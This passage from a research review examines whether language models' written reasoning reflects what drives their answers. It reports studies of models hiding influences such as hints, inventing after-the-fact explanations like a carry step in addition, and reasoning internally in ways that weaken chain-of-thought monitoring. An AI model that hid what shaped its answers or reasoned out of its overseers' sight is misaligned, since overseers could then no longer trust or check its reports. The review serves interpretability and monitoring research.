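| All of it | 73.5 | 63.9 |
| The beginning | 73.7 | 61.0 |
| The end | 71.8 | 57.0 |
| The beginning and the end | 75.2 | 64.5 |
| The same amount, but random steps | 70.9 | 58.2 |

Both models did slightly better without the middle of the trace than with the whole trace, but the improvement is too small to mean much. For the larger model, nearly all of it came from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where it amounts to between one and two extra correct answers. Still, accuracy also held up in two further experiments with 100,000 traces.

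Removing random steps did hurt performance, so models don't learn equally well from any chain with missing steps. The middle of these traces seems to be a special case, since Hwang and colleagues found that it often contained repeated checks, abandoned attempts and unnecessary detail. In the hospital story, by contrast, all four intermediate events are necessary. The experiment shows that training judged only by final accuracy puts little pressure on a model to write the middle of its reasoning, whether or not a reader needs it, but it doesn't show that models can do without necessary steps.

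The models also did not simply learn to jump from the beginning to the end. Compared with models trained on whole traces, they wrote less on problems where those models wrote more than 15,000 tokens, but more on problems where those models' traces were shorter. This seems to conflict with the chemistry experiment, where models readily learned to omit the trace. The kind of gap may explain the difference. An empty trace appears at the same point in every reference, and a model can reproduce it with a token or two, whereas a cut in the middle of a long trace is a single jump among hundreds of steps that follow one another normally.

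Accuracy also depends on things that have little to do with coverage, such as wording and style. When Hwang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 shorten the traces while keeping the essential content, the 32-billion-parameter model's average fell from 73.5 to 60.1. They think the summaries disrupted the original wording and structure. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that small models often learned more from traces written by other models than from correct solutions written by people, even when all the model-written traces ended in wrong answers. This was partly because the model-written text was closer to what the small models would have written themselves, and so easier to learn. A model may therefore learn less from a complete human explanation in an unfamiliar style than from a flawed explanation in a familiar one.

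Removing steps from the training data is different from interrupting a model while it reasons. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that models whose reasoning was cut short could do worse than models that answered without reasoning, especially DeepSeek-V3.2. But models can learn to cope with interruption. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* trained models to give the answer they would have reached with full reasoning after seeing only the first part of it. The models then wrote shorter traces even without interruption, although the training had never rewarded brevity.

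Better prediction may reduce the pressure further. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average next-token loss. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. A model that can do more of the reasoning without writing it out depends less on written steps to get the answer right.

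### Whether fine-tuning changes faithfulness

The missing steps discussed so far have been events in a story or stages in a solution. The next-token loss helps even less in teaching a model to disclose what drove its answer, because the reference explanation is the same whatever the model did. If the reference lists the six events of the hospital story, a model swayed by the consultant learns to list those events and omit the consultant.

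In 2024, researchers began testing how ordinary fine-tuning affects faithfulness. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and maths questions. Only the maths data included reasoning steps. Before and after fine-tuning, they cut each model's chain of thought short, replaced part of it with filler, or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed.

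After fine-tuning on the medical or common-sense questions, Llama more often gave the same answer when part of its written reasoning was missing, so its answers depended less on that reasoning than before. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little, but GPT-4's answers on most of the question sets hadn't depended much on its later steps before fine-tuning either.

One example suggests a simple reason for Llama's result. The question describes a man who wears contact lenses and has a painful eye and blurry vision. Before fine-tuning, Llama worked through his age, job, medical history and examination. Afterwards, it wrote that he had pain and blurry vision and needed immediate attention, then repeated this in step after step. Cutting such a chain in half removes nothing useful, so the answer is unlikely to change. Some of the apparent fall in faithfulness may therefore be due to worse reasoning rather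 than better-hidden reasoning. The tests that Lobo and colleagues used, like the filler-token test, also can't detect omissions.

Fine-tuning on more faithful examples gave mixed results. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some ways of selecting these examples made GPT-3.5's reasoning more faithful on maths and logic questions, but the same approach could leave Llama-3-8B-Instruct less faithful than fine-tuning on ordinary examples did. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, faithfulness rose but accuracy fell by about 20%.

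*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on two million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. After fine-tuning, the models wrote more hesitations, doubts and corrections, but these didn't correspond to lower confidence inside the model. The training had taught them to sound like a cautious reasoner, so a reader who took "wait, let me check" as a sign of real doubt would often be misled.

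## How the written steps relate to the computation inside the model

A language model can work out an intermediate fact and use it without writing it down. It can also write a step that has almost no effect on its answer. Researchers have found examples of both by examining models' internal computations and by rerunning models from different points in the text they had written.

### Inference that leaves no text

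A model produces each token by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which transforms what it receives from the one below. These numbers can hold intermediate results that a reader never sees, because only the token appears as text.

A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas can reply "Austin" without writing "Texas", even though the answer depends on two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this kind of hidden inference. In one study it describes, early layers identified the intermediate fact (in this example, that Dallas is in Texas) and later layers used it to find the answer. Many wrong answers occurred when a model identified the intermediate fact too late. The researchers corrected some of these errors by feeding the late result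 back into an earlier layer and rerunning the layers after it.

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before producing a token. Pan and colleagues cite proofs that a standard model can't solve some problems in a single pass if the number of steps required grows with the length of the input. Writing a step down gets around this limit because the model can take its own text as input and run through its layers again.

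Models can also skip the middle fact. If Dallas and Austin often appear together in the training text, a model may link them directly. In another study from the survey, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed questions that models could answer with such shortcuts.

An explanation may therefore leave out "Texas" for two reasons. The model may have used the fact that Dallas is in Texas without writing it, in which case the explanation omits a step. Or the model may have gone directly from Dallas to Austin, in which case an explanation that cited Texas would be unsound, even though a reader still needs that step to understand the answer.

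### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the internal steps that led a model from one prompt to its next token. A model's neurons are hard to interpret, partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic replaced some of a model's components with new ones trained to give nearly the same output. The new components consist of *features*, each of which tends to become active for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

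The researchers then run a prompt and record which features become active and how much each contributes to the others and to the next token. They draw these as a graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. Because the replacement model only approximates the original model, the graph is a hypothesis. They test it by changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

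Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is strong evidence that the model was using Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both the two-step route and the shortcut.

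#### 36 + 59

The same model added 36 and 59 in an unfamiliar way. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get around 92. Another path worked like a lookup table for last digits, where 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That explanation omits the estimate and cites a carry that was not in the graph. The mismatch may arise because training texts contain many descriptions of carrying, so a model can learn to write one whether or not it calculates that way.

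A third example is more worrying because the model wrote its steps before its answer. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, the value needed to reach 4. According to the graph, the model had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the hint, but it presented the value as the result of an ordinary calculation in its chain of thought.

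These examples show what can happen but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a model from 2024, reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Silent corrections and latent shortcuts

Some mismatches are visible in the text itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for them in answers to naturally worded questions, without planting hints or editing the models' reasoning.

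In *silent error correction*, a model writes a mistake and later continues as if it had written the right value. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model calculates the third side as 16 cm, but when it adds up the perimeter, it uses the correct length of 13 cm and gets 30 cm. The written steps would give 33 cm. The model must have obtained the 13 in some other way, and the text doesn't mention the change.

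A *latent shortcut* is an unwritten route to the answer, such as a solution memorised in training. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on problems from the Putnam, a very hard maths competition for university students. The models occasionally made a nonsensical simplification or leap and still gave the correct solution, which the written argument could not have produced.

Accounts differ on how common these cases are. Barez and colleagues write that silent corrections appear frequently in multi-step maths problems, citing Arcuschin and colleagues, who themselves call the misleading cases they document "real, though rare" and say that most chains remain faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues' own description deserves more weight, but it can only cover mismatches that someone can detect. A silent correction leaves an inconsistency in the written steps, but a model may use a latent shortcut and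 still write a coherent argument. As Barez and colleagues point out, the shortcut could then be found only by examining the model's internals.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two studies from 2023 in which models often reached the same conclusion after researchers deliberately introduced errors into the logic of their written reasoning. This result alone doesn't show whether the models silently corrected the errors or had never relied on the written reasoning.

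Arcuschin and colleagues reasonably conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for flagging unreliable answers than for confirming good ones. The 16 in the triangle problem is a reason to check the answer, but a chain without visible errors is much weaker evidence that the model reasoned as written.

### Which sentence led to which

Other studies start from the written steps and test what each one does. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) treated every sentence of a chain as a step. They removed one sentence, kept everything else, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the later step depended on the removed one. They always used the model's most probable token, so random sampling could not have caused the change.

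Levy and colleagues mapped which earlier steps influenced later ones in 30 reasoning chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for school maths problems. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a later step and four earlier ones, only one of which had influenced it. Participants even saw how the later step would begin without the influential one. They picked the right step 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question made a significant difference. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

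One question is about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. A later step in the model's reasoning is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that states the length of a sprint did not affect this step, probably because the model could still read the length in the question. But without the step "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," the model began to plan its approach instead of stating the length.

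This example also shows the limits of the test. The participants failed to predict what the model would write next, but they may still have understood how it solved the problem. The models got all these easy problems right, and Levy and colleagues did not measure whether removing a sentence changed the final answer. Removing one sentence at a time can also miss a fact that the chain states twice. Results also varied by model, from 38% for DeepSeek-R1's chains to 21% for Qwen3-32B's, and 21% is worse than guessing.

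### Which steps change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the final answer. They stopped a chain at every step and had the model finish it 50 times. The share of these attempts that end in the model's original answer is the value *V* of the text so far. A step's importance, which they call its *advantage*, is the difference it makes to that share:

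$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here *s* is the text before the step, *a* is the step, and *Q* is the share of attempts that end in the original answer once the step is in place.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about whether it had made a mistake. The first, about the problem set-up in general, had no effect. The second, about the coordinates of one point, led it to a sign error and raised the chance that it would give its final answer from about 52% to 94%. In the main test, with Qwen3-1.7B answering maths problems without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. The share was even lower in thinking mode, where chains are hundreds of steps long.

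Language models were poor at finding these turning points by reading the text. Du and colleagues therefore trained models specifically for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each model rated most important. In solutions with a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of those steps were turning points, compared with only 8% to 16% in correct solutions. The researchers suggest that turning points may be easier to find in wrong solutions partly because they are often the sentence that states the answer.

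A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a long logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly every time. An error in one part could make the answer wrong, but the model never makes one, so writing that part doesn't change the chance of success. Similarly, if a model explaining the hospital story always wrote that the patient fainted, that step would have an advantage of zero. The 1.8% therefore includes only steps that change the chance of success, and a chain may still need the other 98%.

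Du and colleagues may overstate one of their findings for this reason. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it began to write. But each attempt behind these figures includes all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so a model that reliably works out the answer as it writes would produce the same result.

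### Writing on after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two methods to test whether a model already has its answer partway through its written reasoning. They trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal numbers, and they interrupted the model and made it answer at once. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same part of the reasoning and judged whether the text had reached an answer yet.

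If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader could, the model's text reads as if the answer were still undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning. They scored it by comparing how fast the probe's and the reader's predictions improved as the chain went on, with 0 meaning that both improved at the same rate.

| Model | General knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux) | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
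|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the general knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the text became as informative only later. On the science questions, the probe started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 it improved in step with the text. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the general knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. The later steps may still have been useful as checks, but on the general knowledge questions they rarely changed the answer.

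Some of the visible hesitation was real, in that models went back on a step or expressed a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially. This is more encouraging than the earlier result for models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces, whose expressions of doubt did not match their internal confidence. However, Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether the hesitation and the shift happened at the same point in the text.

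A hint can also settle the answer early. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue like those in hint tests. At least one step changed the likely answer in 58% of the responses without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. In most of the responses with the cue, even a sentence that mentioned the cue would not have changed the likely answer, because the cue in the prompt had already fixed it.

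### Dependence that the text doesn't account for

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a measure that compares what each step relies on with what the text presents as its support. They first draw a graph of the argument, in which each step is linked to the smallest set of earlier steps that it follows from. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of the step depends on that support, and how much it depends on the rest of the chain:

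$$D_1 = \sum_i I\big(A_i;\ \text{other earlier steps} \mid q,\ \sigma(A_i)\big) \qquad D_2 = \sum_i I\big(A_i;\ \sigma(A_i) \mid q\big)$$

$$\text{unfaithful share} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

In this formula, *q* is the question, *A*ᵢ is a step or the final answer, and σ gives its supporting steps. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. If a model predicts "the patient fainted" entirely from the supporting step "the blood pressure fell", the fainting step adds nothing to *D*₁. If the prediction also depends on an earlier remark about the wet floor, *D*₁ rises.

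Models with a higher unfaithful share at the answer were consistently less certain of that answer. But the share was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so checking answers is a poor way to detect unfaithfulness.

The measure has two limitations. Every term takes the question *q* as given, so the measure would not count the influence of the consultant's line, which is part of the prompt. It also treats all unexplained dependence alike. The sentence "Let me break this down step by step" gives no logical support to any later step, so any effect it has counts as unfaithful, even if it only changes the order in which the model writes things.

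### Harder problems with no written steps

Models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down. This ability is linked to perplexity, as described in the previous section, and OpenAI found in November 2026 that some changes to a model's architecture also improve it. One such change may be the looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once and so fits more steps between one token and the next. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way.

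The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test had managed problems of about six minutes at most.

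Both times are estimates of difficulty. The test measures what a model can do when it has to work without writing, not how often GPT-6 Astra leaves out steps when it is free to write them. But a model that can solve a six-minute problem without writing down the steps has many more steps it could leave out.

### When a model needs its written steps

A model has to write out steps when a problem needs more consecutive steps than its layers can perform. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that in a standard model, any long enough series of steps has to pass through the text at some point. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until researchers can learn as much from looking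 inside the model as from reading its chain of thought.

The experiments fit this account. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning kept pace with its internal answer on hard science questions but lagged behind it on easy ones. Du and colleagues found that nearly every response to the hardest maths problems contained at least one turning point, while responses to easier problems contained fewer. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, reports a similar pattern in 11 models. The models readily followed simple hints but had to write out their working when a hint required real computation.

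A chain of thought can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach its answer. Korbak and colleagues say only that the text must contain some information that the model uses, and they note that a person may not be able to understand it. It may also leave out something that influenced the answer, such as the consultant's opinion.

When a model can do the steps internally, its answer doesn't depend on writing them, so training and prompting determine whether they appear. An answer also never depends on an explanation written after it. The hospital story has only six events, all stated in the prompt, and a current model could probably choose "clerical error" without writing any of them or mentioning the pharmacy label.

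## Chain-of-thought prompting and other changes made when the model answers

Retraining a model requires access to its parameters and a lot of computing power, so researchers have also tried changing only how the model produces its answer. The simplest change is to have the model reason before it answers instead of explaining its answer afterwards.

### What the order can change

Let *x* be the prompt, *e* the explanation and *a* the answer. The probability that a model writes a particular explanation and answer depends on which comes first:

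$$\text{reasoning first:}\quad p(e \mid x)\ p(a \mid x, e)$$

$$\text{answer first:}\quad p(a \mid x)\ p(e \mid x, a)$$

The answer can depend on *e* only if the model reasons first. In the hospital case, a model that has written "the label showed ten times the correct dose" can use that sentence when it chooses between the wet floor and the clerical error. The main argument for asking for the reasoning first is that the model may then work out part of its answer in text that a reader can check.

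But *x* appears in all four terms. A model that reasons first still has the consultant's line in its input when it answers, and it can follow that line regardless of the reasoning it has just written. The line can also influence the reasoning without being mentioned in it. Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis found both effects. Reasoning first therefore allows the answer to depend on the explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation complete.

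### A direct comparison of the two orders

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, compared the two orders on 20 questions from BBQ, a social bias test, and 20 from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. They used the concept-level score from *Walk the Talk?*, which correlates each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations cite it. They also tried a third prompt, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave an answer, which they evaluated separately.

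| Questions and model | Step by step | Answer, then explanation | Reasoning, then separate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.613 | 0.419 | 0.254 |
| BBQ, Llama-3-70B | 0.683 | 0.530 | 0.400 |
| BBQ, Llama-3-8B | 0.658 | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| MedQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.169 | 0.063 | 0.131 |
| MedQA, Llama-3-70B | 0.217 | 0.145 | 0.093 |
| MedQA, Llama-3-8B | 0.286 | 0.418 | 0.201 |

Step-by-step reasoning scored higher than explaining afterwards in five of the six comparisons, and by 0.07 on average across all six. With so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. For GPT-4.1-mini on BBQ, the 90% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.91 for step-by-step reasoning and from 0.12 to 0.71 for explaining afterwards. Both prompts used the same questions, so comparing the scores question by question would be a more sensitive test than comparing these intervals.

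The right-hand column is harder to reconcile with the idea that order matters. The model also reasoned before it answered in that column, but in four of the six cases it scored lower than when it explained afterwards. Either something other than the order affects the scores, or the scores are too noisy to compare.

Length may be one such factor. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) found that correlation can be a poor measure of faithfulness because it is very sensitive to how wordy the explanations are. The two orders may well produce explanations of different lengths. Correlation also combines omissions with false citations. A model could score higher by citing fewer irrelevant concepts while leaving out just as many important ones, so even a clear difference in correlation wouldn't show that reasoning first makes explanations more complete.

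The effect on accuracy was clearer. GPT-4.1-mini got 92% of the medical questions right when it reasoned step by step and 79% when it answered first. The larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. McMillan and colleagues describe accuracy as comparatively stable across prompts, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1-mini's fall of 13 percentage points.

### Examples, masked prompts and instruction tuning

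McMillan and colleagues also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. They conclude that the number and quality of examples significantly affect faithfulness, but their results don't support any general advice. On BBQ, GPT-4.1-mini's faithfulness score fell from 0.61 with no examples to 0.49 with ten, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 0.66 to 0.68. On the medical questions, it was GPT-4.1-mini that did slightly better with examples. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily throughout.

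They then swapped the examples, so that GPT-4.1-mini saw ones written by Llama-3-70B and vice versa. Scores fell in three of the four comparisons, and the researchers suggest that a model's explanations are more faithful when the examples match its own way of reasoning. In the fourth, Llama-3-70B's score on medical questions rose from 0.15 to 0.24, the largest change of all.

Another prompt hid the key concepts in each question behind placeholders, for example replacing "At the theater" with a marker for a location. The model had to list which placeholders to reveal, and then answered with only those revealed. This should prevent a concept from influencing the answer unless the model selected it. But the method scored lower than ordinary step-by-step reasoning in five of the six comparisons, and it cut Llama-3-70B's accuracy on medical questions from 78% to 61%. It may be hard for a model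 to tell whether a symptom matters while it is hidden.

The largest relative differences came from instruction tuning. On the medical questions, Llama-3-8B scored 0.286 with instruction tuning and 0.019 without it. Llama-3-70B scored 0.217 with it and 0.084 without it. Part of this difference may come from the measurement. The models without instruction tuning often changed their answers a great deal after any edit to the question, and they wrote long, confusing explanations that the judge model may have misread. McMillan and colleagues acknowledge that the tuned models may simply follow instructions more consistently.

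### Stories told backwards and against expectation

None of these experiments measured causal coverage. Two studies of stories come closer, and in both, chain-of-thought prompting helped very little.

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had language models turn known causal chains into about 2,500 short stories. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B whether one event in a story had caused another. The stories stated every causal link plainly. Researchers who hadn't seen the chains could reconstruct them from a sample of 100 stories 98% of the time.

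The models often relied on the order in which a story mentioned events to decide what caused what. In one story, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, but the text mentions the fundraiser first and works backwards. GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order and much worse on reversed ones, because it tended to treat the event mentioned first as the cause. A report on the hospital accident that began with the broken hip and ended with the clerk could lead a model to make the same mistake.

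The other shortcut was to rely on prior knowledge instead of the story. In one story, a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes the character unusually cheerful. A model relying on the story should answer yes when asked whether the job led to happiness. GPT-4o generally found the correct causal relation only when that relation matched what usually happens in the world. Both problems grew worse as the stories became longer.

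Accuracy improved when the model was asked to write out the story's whole causal chain and the answer was read directly from that chain, without consulting the model again. Accuracy was then as high on reversed stories as on stories told in order, and about as high on stories that contradicted common knowledge as on those that agreed with it. It also often stayed high as the stories grew longer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or providing worked examples did not noticeably help.

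Yamin and colleagues then gave the model its own chain together with the story and asked the question again. The entire gain disappeared on reversed stories. The chain (*e* in the notation above) was usually correct, but the model still answered from the order of events in the input (*x*). Reading the answer from the chain alone avoids this because the last step doesn't use the story.

This result is limited evidence about missing steps, because the task supplied the names of the events and tested only how the model connected them, not which events it would include. The models also date from 2024, and the order of events may cause fewer errors in newer ones.

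#### Filling a gap in a story

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether reasoning instructions helped their 20 models fill gaps in stories. The *abductive* instruction was to find the most likely event that would explain the missing part, given the surrounding text. The *causal* instruction was to identify causes and effects around the gap and write a sentence that preserved them. A third was to reason step by step, and a fourth was to compare alternative events. The researchers added each instruction to the same moderately detailed task description.

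Hossain and colleagues report that reasoning instructions improved the quality ratings by less than 1%, with uneven effects. The step-by-step instruction raised them by 0.6%, or about 0.02 on a five-point scale. A moderate description of the task helped more, raising the average from 3.70 with no instructions to 3.80. A longer description with worked examples lowered it to 3.64, and the smallest DeepSeek model's rating fell from 3.32 to 2.33. The researchers think the examples drew the models' attention away from the story.

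This may not have been a fair test of reasoning. Responses could be at most twice as long as the missing text. If that limit also covered the reasoning, a model replacing one sentence had only about two sentences for both its reasoning and its answer. Only one of the five rated qualities included causal structure, along with timeline, characters and tone, and the human raters agreed least on that quality. On Causal-QA, which has questions about particular events in film clips, the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better than the ordinary version.

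### Attribution guidance

If reasoning first doesn't produce a complete explanation, another option is to start from the model's answer and improve the explanation. An *attribution map* scores each part of the prompt by its estimated contribution to the answer. *Faithful Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) uses such scores. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as first estimating which parts of the input drove the answer, then making the model attend to those parts while it writes its explanation. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it produces the next one.

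In the hospital example, a good map would give the consultant's line a high score, and the model would draw on that line more heavily as it wrote. The method mainly targets omission, although drawing less on unimportant details might also reduce false citations. It depends on the map being right. Even with more attention to the consultant's line, the model's explanation could still omit that the line changed its answer, and might instead describe the clerk's error in terms the consultant would use.

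The main drawback is that the method needs access to the model's internals, so customers who can reach a model only through its developer's interface can't use it. Luo and colleagues did not test it, so their experiments don't show whether it works better or worse than removing influences from the prompt.

### FaithLM

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, improve an explanation by contradicting it. They reason that if an explanation describes what the model relied on, telling the model the opposite should change its answer. The procedure has four steps:

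1. A second model, the explainer, writes an explanation of the first model's answer.
2. A language model writes a statement with the opposite meaning.
3. The first model answers the question again with that statement added to the prompt. If its answer changes, the explanation earns a higher score.
4. The explainer sees its earlier explanations and their scores, and writes a new one.

An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), repeated this for 20 rounds. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2 to explain the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, to questions about common sense, reading comprehension and everyday causes. Its final explanations scored higher than ordinary explanations and chains of thought on all three sets of questions. The same scoring can also improve the prompt that asks for an explanation. A prompt improved on one set of questions worked better than a human-written one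 on a similar set, so a developer might not need to improve the prompt again for every new task.

The contradiction test is meant to catch false citations. If the explanation cites a detail that played no part in the answer, denying that detail should not change the answer. The test is much less likely to detect an omission. Suppose the explanation lists the six hospital events but leaves out the consultant. The contradiction might state that the label showed the correct dose and the nurse gave it. The model would then have good reason to stop giving the clerical error as its answer, so the explanation would score well despite omitting the consultant.

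A more basic weakness of the score is that the contradiction is itself a hint. A statement that the clerk was not to blame may change the answer because the model is suggestible, whether or not the original explanation was accurate. Twenty rounds of selection could then favour explanations whose opposites are persuasive. *FaithLM* also uses the same score to improve its explanations and to compare them with the alternatives, so we should expect its explanations to score higher. The 2024 version found that its explanations resembled human-written ones more often than the alternatives did, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

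The contradictions were not always reliable either. On the common-sense questions, automatic classifiers judged at most 86% of them to be dissimilar in meaning, and on the questions about causes, at most 82%.

Each round needs an explanation, a contradiction and a new answer, so 20 rounds take about 60 model calls per question. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) describes a related method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own post-hoc explanations, using several kinds of feedback and no outside supervision.

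### Removing what the explanation left out

Luo and colleagues take the opposite approach and change the answer to fit the explanation. If an explanation doesn't mention something, they remove it from the prompt and ask again. A second model does the editing:

1. It lists the concepts in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains, and the second model notes which concepts the explanation credits.
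3. The second model removes every other concept from the question.
4. The main model answers the shortened question without seeing the original or its first response. The user gets this second answer and explanation.

In the hospital example, the first explanation lists the six events but not the consultant, so the second model deletes the consultant's line. The main model then goes back to B, the wet floor, and explains that answer instead. The user never learns that the consultant had an opinion, but the opinion no longer affects the answer.

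The method targets omission. It ensures that explanations are complete if the second model identifies and removes the concepts correctly and the main model cites the same concepts both times. If only the first explanation cites the wet floor but the new answer still depends on it, the second explanation is incomplete.

#### When the omitted concept is relevant

Luo and colleagues developed the method for influences that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a candidate's gender in a hiring decision. The method is riskier when the explanation leaves out good evidence. In the collapsed cheerleader case from *Walk the Talk?*, pruning would delete the patient's mental status, which Claude relied on but never mentioned. The model would then choose a treatment without that information.

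Pruning can also lower causal coverage. If the first explanation of the broken hip leaves out the pharmacy label, the second model may delete the label from the story, and the new explanation then can't include it. The remaining text may also not make sense, because the nurse's action depends on the label. Luo and colleagues suggest addressing this second problem by using a causal graph of the concepts to decide what to remove.

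#### Results on hints

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on multiple-choice questions with a hint. They compared it with an ordinary prompt and with an instruction to ignore any opinion the user expressed. The table shows the disclosure rate, the concept-level score and Mayne and colleagues' simulatability measure (NSG).

| Model and method | Disclosure rate | Concept-level score | NSG |
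|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary prompt | 22.5% | 0.274 | −0.083 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, told to ignore opinions | 1.9% | 0.475 | −0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, pruning | 100% | 0.873 | 0.211 |
| Gemma-4-12B, ordinary prompt | 12.0% | 0.335 | −0.190 |
| Gemma-4-12B, told to ignore opinions | 0% | 0.574 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-4-12B, pruning | 100% | 0.924 | 0.125 |

The disclosure rate is 100% because of the design, not because the models became more open about hints. Pruning removes every hint that the model doesn't credit in its explanation, so only disclosed hints can still change an answer.

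The concept-level scores also overstate how well the method works. Each prompt had only two concepts, the question and the hint. Once the hint is removed, it has no effect and no explanation cites it, while explanations normally rely on the question, so a high correlation is almost automatic. The NSG is a better test because it measures whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. On average, explanations made these predictions less accurate with an ordinary prompt and more accurate with pruning, although the 95% intervals for pruning extend down to zero. Both scores cover only questions where the hint had originally changed the model's answer, so typical gains would be smaller.

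As a side effect of the instruction to ignore opinions, the models almost never disclosed a hint that still changed their answer. Perhaps a model told to disregard opinions is less likely to write that it followed one.

#### Results on social bias

On 100 BBQ questions, which contain no planted hint, the gains were smaller. These are the concept-level scores:

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-12B |
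|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.780 | 0.733 | 0.622 |
| Told to cite exactly what influenced the answer | 0.807 | 0.740 | 0.663 |
| Question split into parts | 0.825 | 0.781 | 0.717 |
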